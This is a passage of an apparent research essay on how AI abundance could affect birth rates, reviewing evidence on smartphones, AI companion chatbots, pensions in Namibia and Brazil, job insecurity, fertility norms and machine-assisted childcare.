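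By a rough calculation, women aged 30 to 44 account for nearly a third of the missing births in the headline figure. Births to this group rose slightly, and Myers and Hooper estimate that they would have risen by 3.6 to 4.3 per cent without the iPhone. But the Verizon test fails for most of these ages, and Myers and Hooper rest their central claim on women under 25.

They found similar effects for married and unmarried women and for first and later births, but none for Black women, whose births rose by a statistically insignificant 1 per cent. They suggest that Black Americans may have been more likely to own an Android phone, or that the method failed to match earlier trends within this group. They tested neither explanation, and a general theory about smartphones ought to apply to Black women too.

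### Which objections the tests answer

The demographer Jennifer Dowd (2026) objects in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that AT&T did not choose where to build at random. About 66 per cent of people in the average covered county lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in the average uncovered county, and typical household income was $74,000 compared with $56,300. Matching the counties on population helps less than the large sample suggests, because so few uncovered counties resembled the covered ones that the 1,399 uncovered counties have an effective sample size of only 77.

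The population-matched estimates also do badly when Myers and Hooper pretend that the iPhone arrived earlier than it did. In five of the six age groups, the largest false effect is bigger than the actual estimate for 2008. The trend-matched estimates pass this test for women under 25, so they are the better guide, though they rely on only five years of data, 2003 to 2007, for each county's trend.

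Those tests also address much of the objection that teenage births were already falling. These births had been falling since 1991, largely because of better contraception and later first sex, and Hudson and Moscoso Boedo say that phones sped up the existing decline. Matching on earlier trends removes a steady decline from the comparison, but not one that would have accelerated in the covered counties anyway.

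Another doubt is that fast mobile internet may simply have reached places where births were going to fall anyway. Placebo tests on rival networks address this fairly well. Before Verizon sold smartphones, its coverage had no effect on births to women under 25. A similar test on Sprint found no effect for teenagers but a significant fall of about 3 per cent at ages 20 to 24, although the paper's main text describes that result as null. In 2011, the first year when Android phones could have had their full effect, births in Sprint's counties were about 8 per cent lower in both age groups, which supports the view that smartphones in general mattered, not only iPhones.

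The recession is a harder problem because it began in December 2007, within months of the iPhone's launch, and Dowd points out that the housing crash hit urban areas hardest. The tests with false launch dates all use births from before the recession, so they can't show whether the method separates the iPhone's effect from the recession's. The Verizon test covers 2008 and 2009, but it compares counties without AT&T, which are mostly rural, so it could easily miss a slump that was worse in cities. Controls for unemployment and house prices help only if a lost job or a fall in prices affected births equally in both kinds of county.

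Dowd suggests testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts home foreclosures or drug deaths, which a new phone should not cause. If it does, then coverage is reflecting the effects of the recession. If it predicts only births, she would find the result much more believable. Australia avoided the recession and still had the break in teenage births, which is evidence that the recession is not the whole explanation. But that comparison concerns digital technology in general, so it does not support the size of the AT&T estimate.

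Few people had an iPhone at the time, including only 12 to 13 per cent of Americans aged 20 to 24 in May 2011. It also did much less than phones do now. The App Store opened a year after the launch, and Instagram appeared only in October 2010. Myers and Hooper calculate that, if couples formed at random, their estimates would require births in couples where at least one partner had an iPhone to be 14 to 37 per cent lower at ages 20 to 24, and 40 to 56 per cent lower among teenagers. They defend these estimates by arguing that a phone also affects people who don't own one, for example when a party never happens because half the guests stayed in. That is reasonable, but it is hard to believe that this explains the first year, when few teenagers could have afforded the phone and births to teenagers in covered counties were already falling faster.

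Teenagers' sex lives also fit poorly with the explanation that phones lower births because people meet less. In the national survey that Myers and Hooper use, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month was 24 per cent in 2002 and 25 per cent in 2017–2019. The share who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent. Dowd cites research finding that teenage births fell between 2007 and 2012 mainly because of contraception rather than less sex. At ages 25 to 34, by contrast, the share who had recently had sex fell by 10 percentage points or more. Phones may therefore have reduced births among teenagers partly by making it easier to find out about contraception, and among older women in some other way.

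The decline in American births was sharpest among those the parents had not intended. A girl who avoids a pregnancy at 17 may still have two children in her thirties, and few people would say that entertainment had harmed her. The worry about AI, however, concerns children whom people would have wanted but never had. The iPhone study's evidence is strongest for the youngest women, who had the fewest wanted births, and weakest for women in their thirties.

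### Television in Brazil, broadband in Germany

Earlier technologies pushed births in different directions. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of the Brazilian network Globo, whose signal reached different areas in different years. Women had fewer children once they could receive it, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. Most of the leading female characters in Globo's soap operas had no children, and most of the rest had one. Parents in areas with the signal also began naming their babies after the characters, which suggests that the stories influenced them, and not just the time they spent watching.

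Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found in *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?* (2019) that fast internet raised births among highly educated German women aged 25 and over, but they found no such increase among less educated women. They compared otherwise similar households, some of which got broadband later because they were too far from an old telephone exchange. Women with broadband were more likely to work from home or part-time, and they spent more time with their children.

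The German result suggests that more screens don't always mean fewer babies, but AI abundance might not repeat it. Broadband made it easier to combine a career with a child, and people who no longer needed a career would gain little from that. The Brazilian result may carry over better, because it depends on what people see, not on whether they have a job. AI can produce any number of stories, and their effect on births might depend on the kinds of family they show. Research on current platforms is at an early stage. In *Unpacking Discourses on Childbirth and Parenthood in Popular Social Media Platforms*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) note that people who use social media more tend to want fewer children. They analysed 219,127 comments on short videos about parenthood in China, Japan and South Korea. Such comments show what people say about having children, but not whether reading them changes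 anyone's mind.

### AI companions

A television or a phone competes with a partner for time. An AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or lover, also offers some of what people want from a partner, such as attention and someone to confide in.

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 young American adults who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen per cent regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Of these users, 68 per cent said it was at least somewhat true that they found it easier to talk about their feelings with the AI than with real people, and half wished their partner behaved more like the AI. Three in ten said their partner knew nothing about their chatbot use. A Gallup survey found that about 10 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

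Regular users reported less stable relationships and worse communication with their partners. One heading in the report states that AI companions decrease stability, but the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show which came first. Willoughby and colleagues concede that people in bad relationships may turn to a chatbot, or the chatbot may make them invest less in the relationship. The first explanation is plausible because, according to *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), earlier research found that loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships were among the main reasons people sought out AI partners.

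The report comes from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, which aims to strengthen family, religion and constitutional government, and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage. It describes romance with an AI as "counterfeit" before presenting any results. An earlier Wheatley Institute report, *Counterfeit Connections*, linked companion use to loneliness and a higher risk of depression, and its title reflects the same standpoint. This standpoint is a reason to rely on the figures more than on the headings, though it doesn't make the survey answers wrong.

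Other researchers have also found that users of companion chatbots tend to have lower well-being. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reviews that evidence and adds interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with an AI. The same system left some of them better off and others worse off, apparently by intensifying the emotional state they were already in. If so, an average across all users would hide these differences.

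To measure how AI companions affect people, researchers in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the two groups, 183 people in all, showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Participants who wanted connection more saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on their dealings with others. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

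This trial is better evidence about cause than any survey, and it counts against the idea that companions quickly pull ordinary people away from human company. However, it would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and three weeks is a short time for people to give up on dating. The participants also used the chatbot because researchers asked them to. A lonely man who has chosen an AI girlfriend and talked to her every night for two years might respond quite differently. A four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with nearly a thousand people, found that heavier users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use it, so this finding doesn't show which came first.

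None of these studies counted births. At present levels of use, even a strong effect would be hard to see in national figures. If a tenth of young Americans used romantic AI companions and had half as many children as a result, the fertility rate would fall by 5 per cent, from 1.57 to about 1.49. It would also take a decade or more to tell whether they were forgoing children or only delaying them.

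AI companions could spread differently from phones. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's tipping model, much of a phone's value comes from friends who are also on theirs, but an AI companion is just as good when nobody else has one. Setting this network effect (δ) to zero in the paper's example removes the tipping point. People would then leave the social scene gradually as companions improved, without the kind of sudden break that drew attention to smartphones. Each departure would still leave fewer people for the others to meet.

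## Security and the need for children

AI abundance could guarantee an income to both the old and the young, and the two guarantees would affect births in opposite ways. Where there are no pensions and few safe ways to save, grown-up children support their parents, so a guaranteed income for the old removes a reason to have children. But people also put off having children when they don't know whether they will have work next year, and a guaranteed income for the young would remove that obstacle.

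### Children as a pension

Economists call the wish for support in old age the old-age security motive. The idea dates from the 1950s, but good evidence on the motive's strength is recent. *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility* (Rossi and Godard, 2022) studied the spread of state pensions in Namibia, and *Pensions and Fertility* (Danzer and Zyska, 2023) studied a pension reform in rural Brazil.

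The motive depends on risk as well as need. A child may die, move away, stay poor or refuse to help, and by the time the parents find out, they may be too old to have another. They therefore have more children than they would if every child were reliable. Mead Cain suggested in 1983 that couples first work out how many children would keep them safe in old age. Rossi and Godard use a formal version of this rule, in which one helpful child is enough to keep the parents out of destitution. If each child has a chance *s* of helping, and the parents will accept a risk *q* that nobody does, they need the smallest number *n* for which

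(1 − *s*)ⁿ ≤ *q*

If the state will pay an adequate pension with probability *p*, the condition becomes

(1 − *s*)ⁿ(1 − *p*) ≤ *q*

For parents who will accept a 10 per cent risk of destitution, the rule gives these numbers of children:

| Chance that a child helps | No pension | 50% chance of a pension | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
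| 80% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The couple then have this number of children or the number they want for other reasons, whichever is larger. A pension can therefore reduce births only to the number people want for other reasons.

Child mortality lowers *s*. Suppose a child who reaches adulthood has a 60 per cent chance of helping their parents. If only 60 per cent of children survive, *s* is 0.36 and the parents need six births. If 95 per cent survive, *s* is 0.57 and they need three. The average number who grow up also falls, from 3.6 to just under three, because parents need fewer extra children as insurance. Better medicine could therefore lower births in a poor country even without a pension. The rule probably overstates the value of extra children, though, because it treats each child's fate as independent, and a drought or an epidemic can ruin a whole family at once.

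### Namibia and Brazil

Under apartheid, a Namibian's pension depended on ethnic group and on how well the regional administration worked. By the end of apartheid, white pensioners received 382 rand a month, while most Black pensioners received between 55 and 75 rand. The poverty line was roughly 55 rand. Outside the capital's region, the share of eligible Black people who received a pension ranged from 31 to 65 per cent. After independence, a 1992 law promised everyone over 60 the same pension. In 1996, a private company took over the payments, using escorted vehicles that dispensed cash and checked fingerprints. By 1998, 88 per cent of eligible people were receiving a pension, which was worth three times the poverty line.

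Rossi and Godard compared Black women in groups that had poor pensions before the reform with those in groups that had better ones. They left out the capital's region, where births were already following a different trend. In 1992, the total fertility rate was just above six in regions with low pension coverage and just below five in regions with high coverage. The gap shrank to 0.3 by 2000 and disappeared by 2006. After adjusting for wealth, urbanisation, AIDS, child mortality and other differences, they estimate that the reform lowered births by 0.65 children per woman more in the groups that had the worst pensions than in the rest. The change came mainly from women over 30, who stopped having children earlier.

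Most of the effect came from the first improvements. Raising coverage from about a third to a half, and the payment from the poverty line to 1.2 times that amount, reduced births by about one child per woman. Further improvements made no detectable difference. Cain's rule produces the same pattern if each child has a 30 per cent chance of helping and couples want five children anyway. They have seven children if there is no pension, six if a third of old people get one and five if half do. Wider coverage then has no further effect.

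Independence changed much else in Namibia, so pensions may not explain the whole fall in fertility. But the fertility gaps between town and country, rich and poor, and educated and uneducated mothers tended to widen during the 1990s, so a general levelling-out is an unlikely explanation. The pension also had a smaller effect on women who lived with an old person. Rossi and Godard's explanation is that these households shared the pension and the extra money encouraged births, much as lottery prizes do.

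Before 1991, rural workers in Brazil had to prove formal employment to get a pension, and no more than 6 per cent of rural women had a formal job. Only one person per household could claim, starting at age 65, and the pension was half the minimum wage. A reform in 1991 gave rural women a pension at 55 and rural men at 60, whether or not they had ever paid in, and raised it to the full minimum wage. The expected value of a rural couple's pensions roughly tripled, while little changed for urban workers.

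Danzer and Zyska used surveys of about 1.4 million women to compare births among rural and urban workers, which had followed similar trends before the reform. A rural woman's chance of having a baby in a given year fell by 0.9 percentage points, or 8 per cent, relative to the urban trend. The whole effect came from women aged 30 to 44, whose chance fell by 24 per cent. The probability of a third child fell by about 10 per cent, of a fourth by 19 per cent and of a fifth by 29 per cent. First and second births did not fall, and childlessness did not clearly rise.

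The estimated long-run effect is much larger. By 2010, the reform had apparently reduced completed fertility among rural women by 1.3 children, after adjusting for schooling, marriage and work. Without those adjustments, the gap between rural and urban women narrowed by only about one child, from 2.3 to 1.3. Danzer and Zyska are more cautious about the long-run estimate because other changes, such as the cash payments to poor families that began in 2004, could have contributed to the decline.

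These studies suggest that AI abundance could greatly reduce births in poor countries without pensions. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa have no social pension. Rossi and Godard predict a fall of about one child per woman in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya if at least half of old people received a pension at the poverty line. Where there is no pension, they think the fall could be as large as two children, though they call this speculative. An income from AI could be far more generous than Namibia's pension, but the extra money would reduce births little further once people felt safe. A fall from six children to four would still leave fertility well above replacement.

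Fertility could also fall quickly. Older women adjust first because they can stop having children, so Rossi and Godard expect most of the change within a decade. But people would have to trust the guarantee. Most Brazilians learned what the reform meant by seeing elderly relatives receive the money. A company's promise to share AI profits in thirty years would probably persuade fewer people to have a smaller family.

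### What remains of the motive in rich countries

Guaranteed support in old age seems mainly to stop couples from having a fourth or fifth child, and few couples in rich countries have that many. Most people there also have a pension already. By Cain's rule, AI could therefore hardly lower births there any further by making old age secure.

Rossi and Godard discuss a different model with less reassuring results, in which Michele Boldrin, Mariacristina De Nardi and Larry Jones compared two assumptions about families. Pensions barely affect births if parents have children because they care about the children's lives. But if children care about their parents and support them, a pension reduces what each child gives, which makes children a worse investment. Under this second assumption, a pension that takes 10 per cent of workers' pay, roughly the American level, lowers fertility by 20 to 25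 per cent compared with having no pension. Raising the share to 25 per cent, roughly the Italian level, lowers it by about another 30 per cent.

On this second assumption, pensions account for about 40 per cent of the American fall in fertility between 1950 and 2000 and at least half of the fall in much of Western Europe. The starting year is a problem because 1950 was during the baby boom, which pensions cannot explain. The model's estimate for 1950 is 2.2 children per woman, but the actual American figure was about 3.0.

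If this model is right, a more generous retirement would keep lowering births even in the United States. The African and Brazilian evidence fits Cain's rule better, since the effect faded in Namibia once protection was moderate and did not extend to first or second births in Brazil. But this evidence can't show whether some couples in rich countries have a second child partly as insurance. Francesco Billari and Vincenzo Galasso, cited by Danzer and Zyska, found that people whose pension prospects worsened under Italian reforms in the 1990s had more children. The cuts made these people poorer, which by itself should have lowered births, so some Italians probably still had children partly for security in old age.

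Old people also need help that a pension doesn't provide, such as company or someone to deal with a hospital. AI might take over part of this. In *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, Adserà (2025) mentions robots for elderly care in Japan and South Korea, and a survey of 65 AI researchers. On average, the researchers estimated that within a decade machines could take over 44 per cent of the time people spend on unpaid housework, but only 28 per cent of the time they spend on unpaid care. Better machines would remove another reason to have a child, but it is hard to know how many people have children to get this kind of help in old age.

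AI could also weaken one pressure toward higher fertility. When workers' contributions pay for pensions, everyone's retirement depends on somebody having children. Danzer and Zyska calculate that by 2011 the long-term cost of Brazil's reform was about 1.7 per cent of GDP a year, and that nearly four fifths of it came from the loss of future contributors. A shortage of workers may force a government to cut pensions, and the Italian result suggests that such cuts would reverse some of the fall in births. If AI paid for pensions, a shortage of workers would no longer be a reason to cut them.

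### Insecure work

A child is a commitment of twenty years or more, so people unsure of their income have good reason to wait. Some wait too long and end up with fewer children than they wanted, or none. But unemployment also frees up time, and a woman with poor job prospects gives up less by having a baby now.

Alderotti, Vignoli and colleagues (2021), in *Employment Instability and Fertility in Europe*, combined the results of European studies to see which of these effects is stronger. They compared people who were unemployed, on temporary contracts and in permanent jobs, and concluded that insecure work lowers births. Unemployment lowers births more than temporary contracts do among men, but women on temporary contracts are the least likely to have a child. A possible reason is that an unemployed woman has time and little to lose by having a child, while a woman on a temporary contract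 might lose her chance of a permanent job.

Two of the findings suggest a guaranteed income would help. The effect is worst in southern Europe, where governments give families and the unemployed the least support. It also looks smaller in studies that account for income and partners, so part of the harm seems to come from having less money or a partner who is struggling too. But the effect has grown stronger over time, and money may not be the whole reason.

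Work has also become less of an obstacle to motherhood. In *The End of an Era*, Matysiak and Vignoli (2025) analysed 94 studies from Europe, North America and Australia. Between 1950 and 1979, women with jobs were about 15 per cent less likely to have a child than women without jobs. The difference was about 12 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s and close to zero after 2000, although only 76 of the 572 estimates come from this last period. Women with jobs are now more likely than those without to have children in the Nordic countries, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but still less likely in Germany and southern Europe.

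This makes it harder to predict how births would change if AI took over most work. In Becker's model, a job makes children more expensive, so losing it should raise births as long as income holds up. But many couples may now want a job before they start a family. If they want it for the pay, a dividend from AI could replace it. The dividend would be a poorer substitute if a job also shows a possible partner that someone is dependable, or makes people feel settled in life.

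Permanent security might still raise births in rich countries, but only among people who now feel insecure. If a fifth of adults were insecure and had 20 per cent fewer children than everyone else, making them secure would raise a fertility rate of 1.57 to about 1.64. That gain would be worthwhile, but it would close only about an eighth of the gap to replacement.

### The years before abundance

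Before AI makes anyone's income secure, it may make many people's jobs less secure. Research on industrial robots offers some evidence of how that could affect families. Adserà cites work by Anelli and colleagues, who found that robots in the United States damaged men's job prospects, made men less attractive as husbands and shifted births outside marriage. That shift alone does not show that women had fewer children. For Europe, Adserà cites Matysiak and colleagues as evidence that the effects of automation and remote work are mixed and depend on parents' education and how many children they already have.

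Other losses of factory jobs did reduce births, especially among less educated men. A rise in teenage births sometimes offset part of the decline, but Adserà expects less of this in future because teenage births have fallen so much.

According to an International Monetary Fund report that Adserà discusses, women and highly educated workers are more likely to have jobs that are heavily exposed to AI, though many of these jobs may benefit from it. Some of the studies that Alderotti and colleagues review suggest that highly educated women are especially likely to delay motherhood when work is uncertain. AI could therefore reduce births among highly educated women, whom factory robots largely did not affect, even if most of these women eventually kept their jobs. Adserà proposes how this might happen but does not measure AI's effect on births.

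A decade of insecurity would matter most to women who had no time to have children afterwards. Suppose women have 1.57 children on average, spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 40, and insecurity cuts births by 20 per cent at every age for ten years. Women aged 25 at the start would have about 0.2 fewer children by age 35, but they would have five years to catch up. Women aged 30 at the start would also have about 0.2 fewer, and at 40 they would be too old to catch up. Girls aged 15 at the start would not be affected. Once the insecurity ended, women could go back to having as many children as before, but there would be fewer potential mothers a generation later.

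In countries without pensions, an insecure transition might have a different effect. If AI destroyed the jobs young people there would have taken, each child would be less likely to be able to support elderly parents. By Cain's rule, couples would then need more children, even though they would find it harder to feed them.

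## Norms about parenthood, and whether low birth rates correct themselves

Money, free time and security affect how many children a couple has, but so does the size of other people's families. A woman whose friends are mostly childless has people to share that life with and seldom needs to explain it. In the same town, a couple with four children may find that flats are designed for smaller families and that few neighbours can share the school run. A small fall in births can therefore lead to a further fall. Whether low birth rates correct themselves depends on how strong this feedback is and whether anything outweighs it.

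### How families influence one another

Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum (2026), in *Low Fertility Around the World*, describe the feedback with a simple model. A couple gain ν from each child and pay a cost of λ*n*² for *n* children. They also lose (χ/2)(*n* − *ñ*)² if their number differs from *ñ*, the usual number in the group they compare themselves with. Their best choice is

*n* = (1 − θ)*n*₀ + θ*ñ*, with θ = χ/(2λ + χ)

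Here *n*₀ is the number they would have if other people's choices didn't matter, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the group influences them.

In the studies Nakakuni and colleagues review, one more child per family in the comparison group typically raises a person's own number of children by 0.1 to 0.6. The highest estimates come from China. Rossi and Xiao estimated the effect from the gradual spread of a 1970s campaign for later marriage and smaller families, and found that a woman had 0.63 fewer children when similar women in her prefecture had one fewer. This figure may be too high because the campaign also pressured each woman directly, and that pressure is hard to separate from her neighbours' influence. American women whose parents were immigrants had about 0.2 more children for each additional child per woman in their father's home country.

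Studies of workplaces give less consistent results. Swedes were 11 per cent more likely to have a first child one to two years after a co-worker did, though some may only have brought forward a birth they had already planned. A Danish study found that colleagues' births made people less likely to have a child. This may be because colleagues compete for the same promotion or find it hard to take leave at the same time.

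The lottery studies leave out this feedback, because they measured what happens when one household gets richer and its neighbours stay the same. Suppose AI would lead each couple to have 0.1 fewer children if nobody else changed. Once everyone responds to everyone else, the average falls by 0.1/(1 − θ), which is 0.11 if θ is 0.1 and 0.25 if θ is 0.6. The same formula applies to a change that raises births, so norms could more than double the effect of AI abundance on fertility without determining whether it is a rise or a fall.

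If people compare themselves with their parents' generation, the effect takes longer. If couples' own wishes drop once, from 2.1 children to 1.5, and θ is 0.6, the first generation has 1.86 children, the next 1.72 and the one after that 1.63. Births therefore keep falling for most of a century after the cause has stopped changing. If the cause disappeared, births would return to 2.1 just as slowly. With stronger feedback, a society can have two stable birth rates and may stay at the lower one even after the cause has gone. Nakakuni and colleagues suggest that this may matter for understanding the countries with the very lowest fertility.

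### Parenthood's place in a good life

Kearney and Levine call the change in rich countries "shifting priorities". They start from Becker's model and add the social setting in which each generation grows up, including the other respectable ways for adults to spend time and money. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, they conclude that the decline probably reflects changing norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure.

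The theory fits a lot of evidence but is hard to disprove, because almost anything that makes life without children more attractive counts as a shift in priorities. According to *New Paper Explores Complex Factors Behind Declining Fertility*, a friendly review from the Institute for Family Studies, researchers have proposed many causes and found a little support for each.

Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, try to measure how much each attitude contributes. They use two international surveys, each carried out twice about ten years apart. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of children people considered ideal fell from 2.42 to 2.31. Over a similar period, the share who intended to have a child within three years fell from 28 to 21 per cent. More people saw children as interfering with their parents' freedom, more approved of mothers of young children having jobs,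 and fewer believed that women or men need children for a fulfilled life.

The belief that a full life requires children changed the most and contributed the most to the fall in intended births, especially among less educated women. Conflict between work and family and changes in who does the housework contributed little. But this accounting exercise can't show that the belief changed before intentions did, because someone who has decided against children, or never found a partner, has a good reason to stop believing that a full life requires children.

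Young women's desire for children has sometimes fallen very fast. Thompson cites a Chinese survey in which the share of young women with no desire for children rose from about 5 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2023. In the United States, *Declining Birth Rates in the US* (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026) compared generations of women at the same ages and found a large drop in the desire for children only in Generation Z, the youngest. Most of these women still have many years to change their minds.

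AI abundance could move these beliefs in either direction. In surveys cited by the Institute for Family Studies, more Americans rate job satisfaction and close friends as very important to a fulfilling life than rate marriage or children as very important. If AI took over most jobs, some people who would have put their energy into a career might put it into a family instead. But concern about losing freedom would probably grow, because a baby disrupts a life of travel and long free evenings more than it disrupts one already scheduled around a job.

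The economist Claudia Goldin puts more weight on conflict between men and women. *Why Fertility Has Declined Everywhere* (Goldin 2026) argues that women with an education and a career will have children only if they can trust the father to share the work. Rapid economic growth makes this harder because norms don't have time to adjust. Sons benefit from their parents' traditions and keep them, while daughters gain more by dropping them. Countries that grew in a sudden burst after the Second World War therefore had larger falls in births than countries that grew steadily.

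AI could bring the fastest growth yet, but that growth might not lower fertility in the way Goldin describes. The growth Goldin studied opened careers to women, while AI might make careers less important for both sexes. If machines also did the housework, couples would have less to disagree about.

### Zero, one, two or three children

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick favour changing norms as an explanation for the worldwide decline in fertility, though "more by elimination than by conviction". They think smartphones sped up the decline more than they caused it, and that housing prices have no clear effect. They conjecture that the cause is modernity, meaning a society built around large organisations and formal credentials, in which a third child is expensive and having none is cheap. Women's position outside the home has also changed more than men's position inside it.

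They add that because children come in whole numbers, it takes very little to move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. This invented example shows how 100 women could get there:

| Number of children | Women in the earlier generation | Women in the later generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| One | 20 | 38 |
| Two | 50 | 34 |
| Three | 20 | 8 |
| Total children | 180 | 130 |

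Twelve women stop at two children instead of three, 28 stop at one instead of two, and ten have none instead of one. Each of these women has just one child fewer, and women still usually have one or two. Yet the later generation of children is 62 per cent of the size needed for replacement, down from 86 per cent.

Still, having one child fewer is a big change in behaviour for half of these women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's claim that whole numbers make fertility fragile holds only if many couples are nearly undecided. Suppose each couple has an exact wish, such as 1.7 or 2.3 children, and rounds it to the nearest whole child. If wishes are evenly spread, lowering every wish by 0.1 leads one couple in ten to have one child fewer, so the average falls by 0.1, just as it would without rounding. If half of all couples were less than 0.1 above a rounding point, such as 1.5, the same change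 would lower the average by 0.5.

If modernity causes low birth rates, AI could weaken its effect. Parents might stop paying for years of schooling if a degree no longer led to a job, which would make a third child cheaper. But they might keep paying because degrees would still give status.

The worry about AI companions is mainly that they could keep people from forming couples, so it matters whether childlessness or smaller families did more to lower births. In *Childless or Child-fewer?*, Geruso and Spears (2025) calculate a generation's fertility by multiplying the share of women who become mothers by the average number of children those mothers have. In the table, this is 0.9 × 2.0 for the earlier generation and 0.8 × 1.625 for the later one. To find the part of the drop due to childlessness, they multiply the change in the share of mothers by the midpoint of the two averages. That gives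 0.18 of the 0.5 drop, or 36 per cent.

The actual figure for advanced economies is close to this. Women in the latest generations with complete records had on average 0.25 fewer children than those born twenty years earlier, and childlessness accounts for 38 per cent of the fall. It accounts for only 6 per cent of the gap between Indian districts with high and low fertility. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, 2026) also finds that smaller families lowered births in the region more than childlessness did. In 272 of the 683 national generations that Geruso and Spears examined, even mothers averaged fewer than 2.1 children.

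In most places, births have declined mainly because parents are having fewer children, and technology that kept people single would add to that decline. The United States is a partial exception, because first births there have fallen faster than later ones since the 2008 recession.

### No rebound so far

Geruso and Spears found that completed family size has not recovered in 24 countries where it fell below 1.9 children per woman. According to the blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), no later generation in any of them got back to 2.1. Even when Romania banned abortion and made contraception almost unobtainable, births rose only briefly, and the number of children women had over their lives did not change.

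Births have occasionally risen for other reasons. Goldin (2025) notes in *The Downside of Fertility* that most of the few increases in recent history came at the end of an economic slump or a war. The baby boom after the Second World War is the only large one, and it ended within a generation.

This record is good evidence that low fertility does not quickly correct itself, but it has limits. Only women born before about 1980 have finished having children, so most of the 24 countries have had low fertility for just a generation or two. They also went through the same changes at roughly the same time, so they are not 24 independent tests, and none of them had machines that could look after a child.

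Forecasts add little to this record, because they also rely on past births. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* projects, in its central scenario, that fertility will rise slightly on average in the 44 populations that were below 1.5 in 2023, but that all 44 will still be below 1.5 in 2038. The United Nations expects 35 of them to be below 1.5 that year. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rise as women stop postponing births, and then rates of around 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe.

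A scarcity of young workers ought to help low birth rates recover. In *Endogenous Fertility Waves and the Dynamics of Utility* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on an idea of Richard Easterlin's, a small generation has more capital per worker, so it earns higher wages and spends some of the extra money on having more children. Those children form a larger generation that earns less and has fewer children, so births move in waves. The lack of any rebound suggests that this effect is weak or that something else has outweighed it. AI could remove the effect, since a shortage of young people would not raise wages if machines could do their work.

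Habit could also make low fertility persist. *Asymmetric Fertility Elasticities* assumes that people measure their lives against what they are used to, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A couple used to free evenings would then resist giving them up for a child, even if they wouldn't have missed free evenings they had never had. AI abundance would raise the standard of comfort people are used to, and so increase the loss they would feel on having a child.

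The timing of any recovery in fertility would permanently affect population size. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) compares futures in which fertility stays low with others in which it recovers. If women had 1.4 children each until the recovery, delaying it by two generations would leave the population less than half as large.

### Childcare by machine

Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Guillaume Vandenbroucke argued in *The Baby Boom and Baby Bust* (2005) that household appliances caused the baby boom. In their model, rising wages steadily push births down because parents give up more income for each hour they spend on children. In the mid-twentieth century, rapid progress in appliances such as washing machines and refrigerators cut the hours needed to run a home with children, and for a while this outweighed the effect of wages. If they are right,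 AI and robots that cut those hours again could produce another boom.

Martha Bailey and William Collins tested this in *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?* (2011) and found evidence against it. Household technology had been improving quickly long before 1940, while births were falling. Between 1940 and 1960, American counties with more electricity and appliances tended to have lower birth rates, and women who had electricity in early adulthood had fewer children. The Amish, who strictly limit modern household technology, had a baby boom at the same time as everybody else.

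The county comparisons could mislead, because places that got appliances early may have differed in other ways that lowered births. The Amish evidence is harder to dismiss, because something other than washing machines must have raised their births, and it may well have raised other people's too. However, appliances saved more housework than childcare. A machine that could settle a baby at night would reduce work that washing machines hardly affected.

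In the earlier formula for a couple who choose only between children and leisure, the number of children is inversely proportional to the hours each child takes. Raising fertility from 1.57 to 2.1 would therefore require machines to take over a quarter of parents' hours per child. The AI researchers whom Adserà cites expected machines to be able to take over 28 per cent of unpaid care within a decade, which would be just enough. But fertility would rise this much only if parents kept the saved time for another child. If people expect parents to do more for each child, as Kearney and Levine find, parents may use that time for the children they already have.

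Parents may also refuse the help. Many already have reservations about leaving young children in nurseries, and Nakakuni and colleagues model the effect of such a stigma. In their model, the number of children is proportional to

(*w*/*p*)^α × (να − χ)^α / (1 + ν − χ)

where *w* is the wage, *p* the price of bought childcare, ν the weight parents put on children and χ now the strength of the stigma. The exponent α measures how well bought care can replace the parents' own time. If α is 0.3, doubling the amount of bought care lets parents look after 23 per cent more children in the same hours of their own.

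With ν set to 1, a stigma of 0.2 lowers births by a fifth. Halving the price of care raises them by 23 per cent, which almost makes up for the stigma, and cutting the price to a tenth would double them. The couple's only income is their wage, so the model doesn't cover a case in which AI cuts wages but the couple receives a dividend. It also assumes that a robot can keep replacing parents at the same rate however much of the childcare it does, which is optimistic because most people who want children want to spend time with them.

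### Later births and longer lives

Better fertility treatment would help people who want a child and can't have one. Hotchkiss and Partey find that medical difficulty in having children has increased among American women with each generation since the baby boomers. But treatment alone is unlikely to raise fertility to replacement level. The United States is about 0.53 children per woman short, so treatment would have to enable more than half of all women to have one more child. If illness or age kept one woman in eight from having one child she wanted, a perfect treatment would add only about 0.13 children per woman.

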